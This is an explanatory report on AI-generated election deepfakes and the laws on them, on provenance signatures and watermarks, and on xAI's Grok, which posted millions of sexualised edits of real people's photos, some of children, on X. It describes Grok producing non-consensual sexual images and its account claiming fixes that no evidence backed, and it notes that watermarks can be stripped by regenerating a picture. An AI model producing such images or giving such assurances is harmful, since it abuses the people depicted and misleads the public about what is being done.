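On 18 August 2024, Trump posted four screenshots on his own network, Truth Social, with the words "I accept!" According to CBS News' *Trump shares fake "Swifties for Trump" images*, the screenshots came from X. One showed Swift dressed as Uncle Sam, asking people to vote for Trump, and the others showed young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. The Washington Times (2024) reported that only some of the pictures of fans were AI-generated, and 404 Media's *Swift Could Sue Trump Under State Law for Fake AI Endorsement* noted that the T-shirts exist.

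Trump's campaign had apparently not made the images. The Star's *Trump promotes AI images to suggest that Taylor Swift endorsed him* (2024) says that an influencer aligned with Trump had shared them. ABC News' *Trump's post of fake Taylor Swift endorsement* noted that one had a small satire label, but that Trump did not say whether he was joking too. His caption turned an anonymous joke about Swift's vote into a candidate's acceptance of her support, though the label was still visible.

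The post seems to have backfired. When Swift endorsed Kamala Harris in September, she cited the false endorsement as a reason for saying publicly how she would vote. DFRLab found that new fakes then portrayed her as a communist, while Trump's campaign began selling merchandise inspired by her.

404 Media reported that Swift might have had a case under a new Tennessee law protecting people's likenesses. But a false endorsement can be hard to tell from a political cartoon. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Deliberately designed to deceive* (2024), said that a cartoon is clearly permitted if nobody would take it as fact. By that test, the Uncle Sam poster is easier to defend than the realistic pictures of fans.

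*Generative Propaganda* (2025) sorts political uses of AI by whether the use is obvious or hidden and whether the content promotes or attacks someone. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators mostly make the use of AI obvious or use it to promote someone, because hidden attacks carry legal and reputational risks. DeSantis's video was a hidden attack and drew the kind of criticism this explanation predicts. Trump's post mixed obvious and hidden fakes, all of which promoted him.

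### Did the fakes change votes?

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, covered that year's elections in a series of reports called *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*. It counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The Institute found no evidence that such material had measurably altered a result, but stressed how little data exists on whether it changes votes.

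Meta reported in December 2024 that AI-made content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated on its platforms during major elections. This is useful evidence about proportions, but it covers only what fact-checkers found and recognised. The figure also counts ratings rather than views, so a fake that reached ten million people could add no more to it than one that reached a hundred. No one can repeat the measurement for the American midterms of 2026, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025.

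The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the fullest argument that people had exaggerated the danger, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. For every case in WIRED magazine's collection of AI use in elections around the world in 2024, they identified what the AI was for and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. Schneier, in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, quotes their findings that half of the uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that asking why people want misinformation is more useful than asking how others produce it.

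The argument fits both campaign cases. A competent editor could have put Trump's arms round Fauci with ordinary software, and Trump's supporters did not need a photorealistic picture to enjoy the idea of Swift joining them. Schneier, a security expert, agrees with the analysis and adds that people often share such things to show which side they are on. Corrections do little to stop people who share them for that reason.

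But the cost estimate compares single items, and the main advantage of a generator is that someone with no skill can make fifty pictures in an afternoon, as Higgins did. WIRED's collection also contains only uses that somebody noticed. It is more likely to miss a successful fake than a campaign's openly AI-generated advertisement, so the true share of deceptive uses may be higher than half.

In a more direct test of belief, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed Americans fake videos of a politician in invented scandals and found them no more convincing than the same falsehoods in text or audio. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan, because it suggests that a realistic face adds little to a lie people are already willing to believe. However, the videos predate current generators, and a still picture that spreads without a story attached may work differently.

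### Doubt about true pictures

For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain one of three versions of a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. Only one version revealed that it was fake. The deceptive versions did not make people more likely to believe the false statement, but they did leave more people unsure whether it was true. Those who were unsure had less trust in news on social media.

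Politicians can exploit that uncertainty. A week before the Swift post, Trump falsely claimed that a genuine photo of a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-made. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true report of a scandal as misinformation won back some support from people who had read the report as text, but not from people who had seen a video of the scandal. The researchers collected their data before 2023. Viewers had better grounds for trusting video then, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

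Real footage can also look fake. In May 2024, a video spread in which the British MP Rachael Maskell called for continued mass migration. Her lips did not seem to match her words and the BBC logo appeared to move, according to Verdict, but the footage was real. It came from a rally in 2015 and people were presenting it as recent, which a check for AI alone would not have revealed.

These findings are consistent with the reviews of 2024. An election review is designed to find a widely believed fake that might have moved votes, while damage to trust would build up over years and have many other causes. There is reasonably good evidence that AI images decided no major election in 2024. The evidence for the slower effect is a plausible mechanism and some short experiments, but a single viewing in a survey cannot show what years of exposure do.

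By the midterms of November 2026, image generators had become much better. In October 2025, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke words that the real Schumer had given to a news outlet only in print. In Montana, a political committee sent voters AI-made pictures of three candidates holding pride flags. In NewsGuard's test in October 2026, OpenAI's newest generator produced pictures for most of the false claims about candidates, which showed that anyone who wanted to make more faced few obstacles. These examples don't measure what voters believed, so they can't show whether the reassuring conclusion about 2024 still holds.

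### The companies' accord of February 2024

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI in elections. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Stability AI, TikTok and X. The accord covered convincing fake images, audio and video of candidates and election officials, as well as false information about when, where and how to vote. The companies promised to assess their models' risks, work on watermarks and records of origin, look for deceptive content on their platforms, respond to it "appropriately" and tell the public about their policies. The accord ran only until the end of 2024. It did not require anyone to ban or remove deepfakes, and it set no penalty for doing nothing.

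The promises were loose, and the results varied. OpenAI continued to refuse requests for images of American candidates, and Meta reported that its generator had refused 590,000 such requests. Stability AI also signed, but Greene and colleagues found that it blocked almost nothing until shortly before the vote.

In July 2024, the YouTube satirist Christopher Kohls posted a mock advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted it without the label on X, which he owns, and his post drew more than 100 million views.

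A company could therefore follow the accord's wording and change very little. OpenAI's refusals were useful, but they can't be credited to the accord because the company had already banned images of public figures.

### Signed records and hidden marks

The accord's most concrete promise concerned technology for checking where a picture came from. The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The standard attaches a signed record to a file. OpenAI began adding such records to DALL-E 3 pictures in February 2024.

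When a generator finishes a picture $x$, it calculates a cryptographic hash $H(x)$, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one pixel does. (Perceptual hashes, by contrast, tolerate small changes.) The generator combines the hash with statements $a$ about the picture, such as which program made it and when, and signs the result with a secret key:

$$s = \text{Sign}_{\text{secret}}\big(H(x),\, a\big)$$

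Anyone can check the signature $s$ with the company's public key. The viewer's software recalculates the hash from the picture and compares it with the signed hash. If somebody has changed the picture or the statements, the check fails. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the record can show the file's history.

Forging a company's signature is practically impossible, but a C2PA record is very easy to lose. The record is stored alongside the picture in the file, and many websites discard such data when they compress an upload. A screenshot is a new file without the record. All four images in Trump's post were screenshots, so a C2PA record in the originals would not have reached his followers.

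A missing record therefore doesn't mean that a picture is genuine. A valid signature shows who signed the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but a dishonest signer can sign a false statement. The standard is most useful to someone who wants to prove that a picture is real, such as a news agency whose cameras sign every photo. That might help with the doubt about genuine pictures, if viewers check the signatures.

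An invisible watermark avoids the screenshot problem because it is in the pixels. The generator makes tiny changes to the whole picture that together encode a hidden message, and a matching detector reads the message back. Compression or cropping can corrupt some of it, so the detector accepts an imperfect match. Suppose the message has $n$ bits, each 0 or 1. In a picture without a watermark, each bit that the detector reads has an even chance of matching. If the bits are independent, the chance that at least $k$ of them match by accident is

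$$P = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}$$

With 48 bits and a threshold of 41 matches, the detector would falsely label about one in 3.2 million real photos as AI-made. A platform that checked 3 billion real photos would therefore mislabel more than 900 of them. The detector would still recognise a watermark with seven damaged bits, but not one with eight. Lowering the threshold would catch more damaged watermarks but also mislabel more real photos.

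Watermarks survive accidental changes to a picture better than deliberate attempts to remove them. Researchers have shown that running a marked picture through another image generator can remove many kinds of watermark while leaving the picture looking almost the same. Watermarks are easier to avoid with open-weight models. Stable Diffusion's public code added its watermark as a separate step, so users who ran the model themselves could leave it out, as they could the safety filter. Each company's detector normally recognises only that company's watermark.

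The two methods can support each other. A watermark can contain a reference number that lets software find the signed record after a website has removed the record from the picture. This would help with pictures that people copy carelessly, like the ones Trump posted. It would not help with pictures from generators that don't mark their output, which a determined forger will choose.

Labels also give voters little useful information if they cover both retouched photos and images of invented scandals. When Meta began marking images as "Made with AI" in 2024, photographers complained that it had labelled real photos after minor retouching, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

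### California's two laws

The Harris parody led to the most important court case on election deepfakes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). On 17 September 2024, he signed two laws. Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the lawyer and commentator Kelly Chang Rickert, X and the video platform Rumble also sued, and the court combined their suits with his.

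One of the laws, AB 2655, applied to large platforms. Legal Newsline reported that it would have required them to take down prohibited AI content during the 120 days before an election. It also required them to label some content and give users a way to report it. X Corp. challenges these labeling and reporting requirements in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*.

The other law, AB 2839, applied to the people who post. It banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content with malice, from 120 days before an election and in some cases until 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Content was "materially deceptive" if a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record. Anyone who received such content could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a notice that it had been manipulated for satire or parody.

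Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 without discussing free speech. At a hearing on 5 August 2025, he ruled that all of it was overridden by Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, Courthouse News reported. AB 2655 set no fines or damages for platforms, but it let candidates, officials and public prosecutors ask a court to order a platform to comply. Such an order would still treat the platform as the publisher of its users' posts. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025) barred the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. A separate *Joint Stipulation Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) covered Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says that California agreed not to enforce the law.

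### Why Mendez struck down the ban on posting

AB 2839 raised the harder question of whether a state may punish people for convincing political fakes. Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended the law in a preliminary order in October 2024 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024) and issued his final ruling on 29 August 2025 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025).

The judge first decided how strictly to review the law. It applied only to speech on certain subjects, and only to fakes that might harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. A fake that made a candidate look good was legal. The law also gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than ordinary users. American courts apply strict scrutiny to such distinctions, which means the state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive way to serve it.

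California met the first half of that test. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections, and mentioned the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But he found that the state had resorted to censorship without showing that milder measures would fail. Defamation, privacy and copyright laws already help people whose likeness has been abused. The state could also have limited the ban to provable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting, or allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue.

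The two sides disagreed about whether corrections work. California's expert testified that political deepfakes stay in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counter them. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes and to Grok, the chatbot on X, as corrections already operating on a large scale. Mendez found the state's evidence insufficient. This part of the ruling seems too optimistic, since a note on X doesn't appear on copies of a picture posted to Instagram, where the Trump arrest pictures fooled people. But the state had the burden of proof, and the reviews of 2024 contained little evidence to support its case.

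California argued that the law did not cover parody, because parody does not pretend to be authentic. But the state had earlier told the court that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, which weakened the argument. At the final hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the video. Mendez treated this as evidence that the law was too vague, because a satirist could hardly know what was illegal if the state's lawyer didn't.

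The required notice did not save the law. Under the law's size rules, the notice would often have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke". When the state offered to drop the size rules, he replied that if only the labelling duty survived, California would require labels on jokes but not on fakes made to deceive.

Kohls had labelled his video voluntarily, but a mandatory label could still have been a burden, because the law would have taken away his choice of wording and placement. Nor did his label solve the problem that worried Newsom, because Musk reposted the video without it.

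The law also would not have covered either campaign case from 2023 and 2024. DeSantis's video appeared about nine months before California's primary, well outside the 120-day window. The Swift images flattered the candidate who posted them, and Swift was not running for office. A narrower law of the kind Mendez suggested would cover a fake announcement that polling stations had closed, which probably does more direct harm to voters than the video or the Swift images. It would leave rivals and journalists to respond to pictures like the hug with Fauci.

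Mendez's order on AB 2839 protects only the named plaintiffs. In theory, the state could still enforce the law against someone else, who would presumably rely on the order's reasoning. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. The briefs that followed in January and March 2026 dealt with AB 2655, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute still listed the case as open in August 2026.

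### Hawaii and Montana

In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park used similar reasoning to strike down Hawaii's Act 191 in another case brought by The Babylon Bee. The law banned deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Park found the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech.

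Montana's milder 2025 law allowed AI-made campaign material with a disclosure and applied only in the 60 days before an election. Former state senator Dan Bartel and his political committee sent AI-made mailers showing candidates with pride flags and buttons stating their pronouns, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The day before a court hearing in August 2026, the state's election regulator accepted that the mailers were satire and announced that he would dismiss the three complaints about them, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), by Bartel's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

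The case continued, and Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee in September, according to Hansen in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, expected voters to see more AI in advertisements in the weeks before the midterms. The Montana dispute shows why an exception for satire is difficult to administer. Someone evidently found the mailers misleading enough to complain about, and the regulator decided they were satire only after a lawsuit was filed.

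### Minnesota's law survives on procedure

Minnesota's law, passed in 2023, is the most severe of these because it makes posting a deepfake a crime. AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* summarises it as a ban on knowingly distributing deceptive synthetic media within 90 days before an election with the intent to influence voters. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued there too in September 2024.

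A misinformation expert for the state used ChatGPT while preparing a statement for the court, and the statement cited studies that did not exist. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded it but refused to suspend the law, and on 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld her refusal. Franson had waited 16 months after the law's passage to ask for urgent relief, which undercut her claim that the matter was urgent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The appeals judges accepted that she had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue, as Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reported.

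The ruling kept the law in force without deciding whether it is constitutional, and a later decision suggests that the law could still be struck down. In August 2026, the same appeals court reversed a lower court and exempted a conservative group, the Minnesota Voters Alliance, from a different Minnesota law on election misinformation, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). A speaker on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) called laws on fake intimate images "probably much easier to defend" than California's rules, which restricted protected political speech.

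X has also challenged the Minnesota law. In July 2025, Provinzino paused its free speech claims until Franson and Kohls's appeal ended but let its Section 230 claim continue, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December she rejected that claim for lack of standing, because the law punishes only those who spread a deepfake to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had not shown that it ever had either aim. She noted that the company "is agnostic about a user's motivation", according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

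X had therefore lost the right to sue because of its usual defence, that it merely carries what others post. FindLaw notes that the law might apply to X's users but hardly to the platform itself. X amended its complaint. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reported that by September 2026 Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, had asked Provinzino to dismiss the new version on the grounds that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution. It is harder for a platform to argue that it only carries other people's pictures when its own generator produces them.

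## Grok, an image generator inside a social network

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it in public by mentioning its account in a post on X. xAI has owned X since 2025, which gave it control of all four places where a safeguard can be added, from the training data to the platform. xAI also started later than its rivals, so it could have copied the safeguards that had worked for them.

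### Few limits from the start

In August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election, xAI gave paying X users an image generator. It ran on the open-weight model Flux, but users reached it through X, so xAI could have refused any request, though it refused few. People quickly got realistic pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other politicians in invented scenes, some of them violent or criminal. OpenAI was rejecting such requests at the time, and Midjourney was trying to. X had signed the technology companies' election accord that February, but xAI, then a separate company, had not.

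xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora, in December 2024. In August 2025, it released Grok Imagine, which made pictures, turned them into short videos and offered a "spicy" setting for sexual material. A reporter at The Verge tried that setting with a harmless request about Taylor Swift and got a video of her topless, without having asked for nudity.

The people who made sexual pictures of Swift in early 2024 apparently had to get past Microsoft's filters. Grok Imagine was meant to produce sexual material and had no effective check on whom it depicted. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that xAI removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The team responsible for preventing serious harms reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of the year, Grok had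 an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

### Making and publishing in one step

In December 2025, xAI let people edit photos by asking the Grok account on X. Someone could reply to a stranger's photo with an instruction to change her clothes, and Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

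Nudification apps could already make a fake nude of someone from a single photo, but they did it in private, and users then had to decide whether to post the result. Fontana and colleagues argue that Grok merged finding the photo, making the picture and publishing it into one act. The target's photo was already on X, and Grok's answer was itself a public post, so users had no chance to reconsider between making the picture and publishing it. The woman's friends and colleagues could see it under her own photo. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself. Other users could also see from each reply what Grok would do, which probably helped the practice spread.

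The same arrangement gave xAI a better chance of preventing the abuse than any other company had. Its systems processed the request, the original photo, the result and the user's account details before a picture appeared. They did not need to recognise a face, because a request to edit a photo that somebody had posted usually concerned a real person.

### Counting the January images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days from 29 December, and used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the definition, which covered photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. The tool counted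 12,995 such images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all of Grok's images, that gives

$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000. In a random sample of this size, chance would normally shift the total of 3 million by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on so few images, and chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

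The definition creates much more uncertainty than the sampling does. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not consider the prompts, so its 3 million is not a count of victims. It includes pictures of invented people, pictures that people requested of themselves, and jokes like Musk's. The 23,000 is a scaled-up estimate whose definition includes swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Vergnolle nevertheless describes it as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images.

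Two other groups counted Grok's images at about the same time. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to detect women and another to classify each picture as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The research group AI Forensics published its count on 5 January in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Study | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
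|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised people of either sex and any age | 65% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised women | At least 41% |

The results differ about as much as one would expect given the different definitions. Even the lowest share implies 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days. Conger and colleagues compare this with MrDeepFakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison covers scale but not total harm, because a pornographic video is usually a worse violation than a picture in a bikini.

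AI Forensics also found that 6 percent of the images showed public figures. About a third of these were political figures, so politicians appeared in only around 2 percent of the images. Political deepfakes, the risk that had attracted most attention in August 2024, were a small part of what people did with the generator by the time of this analysis.

### What xAI changed in January

The first promise of a fix came from the chatbot's own account, which posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them," as Fatimah (2026) reported on 3 January in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. This was weak evidence of action, because a chatbot can produce such a sentence whether or not any engineer is working on the problem. Large numbers of sexualized images continued to appear for several more days.

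On 8 or 9 January, X began allowing only paying users to request images from the Grok account. Conger and colleagues found that the restriction significantly reduced the number of images. Engadget objected that X had merely turned the abuse into a premium feature. Both are right, since a fee deters casual users but lets paying users make the same pictures. Payment details should also have made it easier to identify people who broke the rules.

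On 14 January, X went further and announced that nobody could prompt the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", and said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. By 22 January, according to Conger and colleagues, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in other tight or revealing clothes. The restriction did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Those pictures did not appear automatically under the victim's photo, but users could post them elsewhere, as they could with the output of a nudification app.

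Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) reports that Musk also said Grok would stop making revealing or sexualised images where they are illegal. There is little evidence of how well such blocks work. If they depend on the user's location, a user in a country without a suitable law could still target a woman in a country that has one.

Several governments acted without waiting for xAI. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists Britain, France, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the Philippines among those that investigated, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok altogether.

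X was slow to remove what Grok had posted. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct web address could still view it. Such material is normally hard to find because it comes from unknown tools and many uploaders, but here the company's own generator had made every picture and its own account had posted it.

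Apple and Google could have put pressure on xAI through their app stores. Twenty-eight women's groups and other organisations asked them to act, but a week after the second restriction both stores still offered Grok. Engadget noted that the two companies had removed similar apps from other developers.

### Three percent of 50,000 conversations

Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence of what remained after these changes. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok. X had declined their request for research access under EU law, so they used ten accounts of their own to read the public page of Grok's replies at random times. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 conversations, and the images were still available for 50,041 of them.

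A language model compared the request, the original photo and the result in each conversation. It flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of all the conversations checked. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the photo. Leaving them out gives 1,469, or 2.94 percent. Nobody could verify consent in either group.

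Three percent of image conversations in the sample came to 41 confirmed cases a day. The true daily number must have been higher, because the sample contained only part of Grok's public output. It is unclear how much higher, because the study did not establish how many images Grok was posting in those weeks. Just before the surge, Grok posted about 35,000 images a day. At that volume, 3 percent would be about 1,000 sexualised pictures of real people a day, and at the volume of early January it would be almost 15,000.

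The true share may also have been somewhat above 3 percent. X may have removed some of the pictures missing from 1,436 conversations because they were abusive. If it removed all of them for that reason, the share would be 5.8 percent. The software could also have missed cases. It missed very few in a check of 200 conversations, half of them flagged and half not. But it had labeled more than 47,000 conversations harmless, and if 1 percent of those labels were wrong, there would be more than 470 additional cases and the share would rise to 4 percent.

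The 65 and 3 percent figures count different things, so they don't show that xAI's measures reduced the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted every realistic picture of a person in swimwear, regardless of who had asked for it, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where Grok fulfilled an explicit request to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before January and say they can't tell whether the share rose or fell. The total number of such pictures on X probably fell, because the fee reduced the number of images of every kind.

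The January filter may have worked best on swimwear, which X had named in its announcement. Only 5.2 percent of the confirmed cases involved a change to swimwear, while more than half involved a sexualised outfit of some kind and 60.4 percent involved more revealing clothing. Without earlier data, this is only a hint, but it fits what Conger and colleagues saw in January.

Three quarters of the cases combined at least two kinds of change, such as a different outfit and a different pose. A blocklist can't handle these requests, because many would look harmless without the photo and some users attached a second picture to show the clothing they wanted. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, the original photo and the result together before Grok posts anything. This check would be slower and would wrongly stop some ordinary fashion edits, but xAI already has all the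 material for it.

The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3 percent of them, or about 310. Suspending those nine accounts would have stopped these cases, at least until their owners paid for new accounts.

### Whom users targeted

In these pictures, 80.9 percent of the people appeared to be women or girls ("feminine-presenting" in the study's terms). This figure is reliable, since the software's labels matched the researchers' judgement in 99.5 percent of a test sample. The imbalance is smaller than among the downloadable models that Hawkins and colleagues examined, nearly all of which depicted women. Musk was among the most frequent targets.

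The study classed 22.7 percent as private individuals, 25.1 percent as content creators and 23.9 percent as celebrities. These figures are much less certain, because the software assigned the right role in only 52 percent of a test sample and even the researchers often disagreed. Fontana and colleagues consider the private share conservative, since some private people may have ended up in other categories. But it could also be too high, because a photo and a short profile often don't reveal that someone has a large following. The finding that users targeted many people who were not famous still seems safe.

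Even the two famous people the software identified most often, an American singer and an American actress, appeared in only 28 conversations each. A list of protected celebrities would therefore have to be very long, and it would still leave out private people. A rule against sexualising any photo of a real person would cover both.

### Grok's website in June

In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that people were publicly sharing guides to evading the restrictions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) noted that xAI had promised months earlier to improve.

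Five months after the scandal, a journalist found dozens of such pictures on a site that xAI runs, and many showed faces that ordinary recognition software can identify. xAI had evidently not searched the site thoroughly. Some of the pictures may have been old, and the number found does not measure how often Grok still made them.

By then SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and xAI's new owner, had estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Clubic reported.

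### The British and European investigations

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under Britain's Online Safety Act a week later (Ofcom, 2026). When X announced its second restriction, Ofcom called it "a welcome development" but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). It also planned to test X and Grok in February and March with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

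The Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material away from users, and remove it quickly once X knows about it. These duties apply to services on which users encounter each other's content. That describes Grok's public replies on X much better than a private session in the Grok app. Ofcom also acknowledged in February that the Act has limits for AI chatbots. A finding against X might therefore do little about pictures that users make in private.

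Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom then set aside X's duties to protect children, without making any finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

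Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued even a provisional decision, though it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. It can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

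The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is mainly examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network, including whether X sent the Commission a risk report before introducing them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risks "seem to have materialised", exposing people to serious harm. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the same law's transparency rules.

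Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle rejects the possible defence that Grok is a separate product, arguing that it is either part of X or a related system that the reports had to cover. This argument is persuasive for Grok's public account, which posts in X's threads, but less clearly so for the separate app. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026, in the week that the EU's new ban on nudification tools took effect.

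Ireland's Data Protection Commission and Britain's Information Commissioner are examining a different question, whether the companies processed people's personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards. Spain's data protection agency had already treated a fake nude as a misuse of personal data when it fined a boy in Almendralejo. The Irish and British regulators are applying similar reasoning to the company whose system made the pictures. That reasoning could also cover images that nobody posted, because making them requires processing a person's photo.

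### Jess Asato's claim

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued xAI in the High Court in London in June 2026 over fake bikini images and invasion of privacy (ABC News, *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company*, 2026). Users had prompted Grok to make pictures of her after she publicly criticised Musk and the chatbot. Her claim includes a video that she says showed her being drugged with chloroform in preparation for a sexual assault.

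*A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Asato's case tests whether a developer is liable for sexualised images that its users generate. Asato alleges misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. xAI can argue that responsibility lies with the users who requested the images, although its own model produced them.

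The defendant, which Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) calls SpaceXSI, denied liability in the defence it filed in November. In the United States, xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on nudification tools.

Asato wants damages and a formal acknowledgement that the company acted unlawfully. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. No filter so far would satisfy a strict reading of "permanent". In OpenAI's own tests, even its filters for Sora let through some sexual videos of real people.

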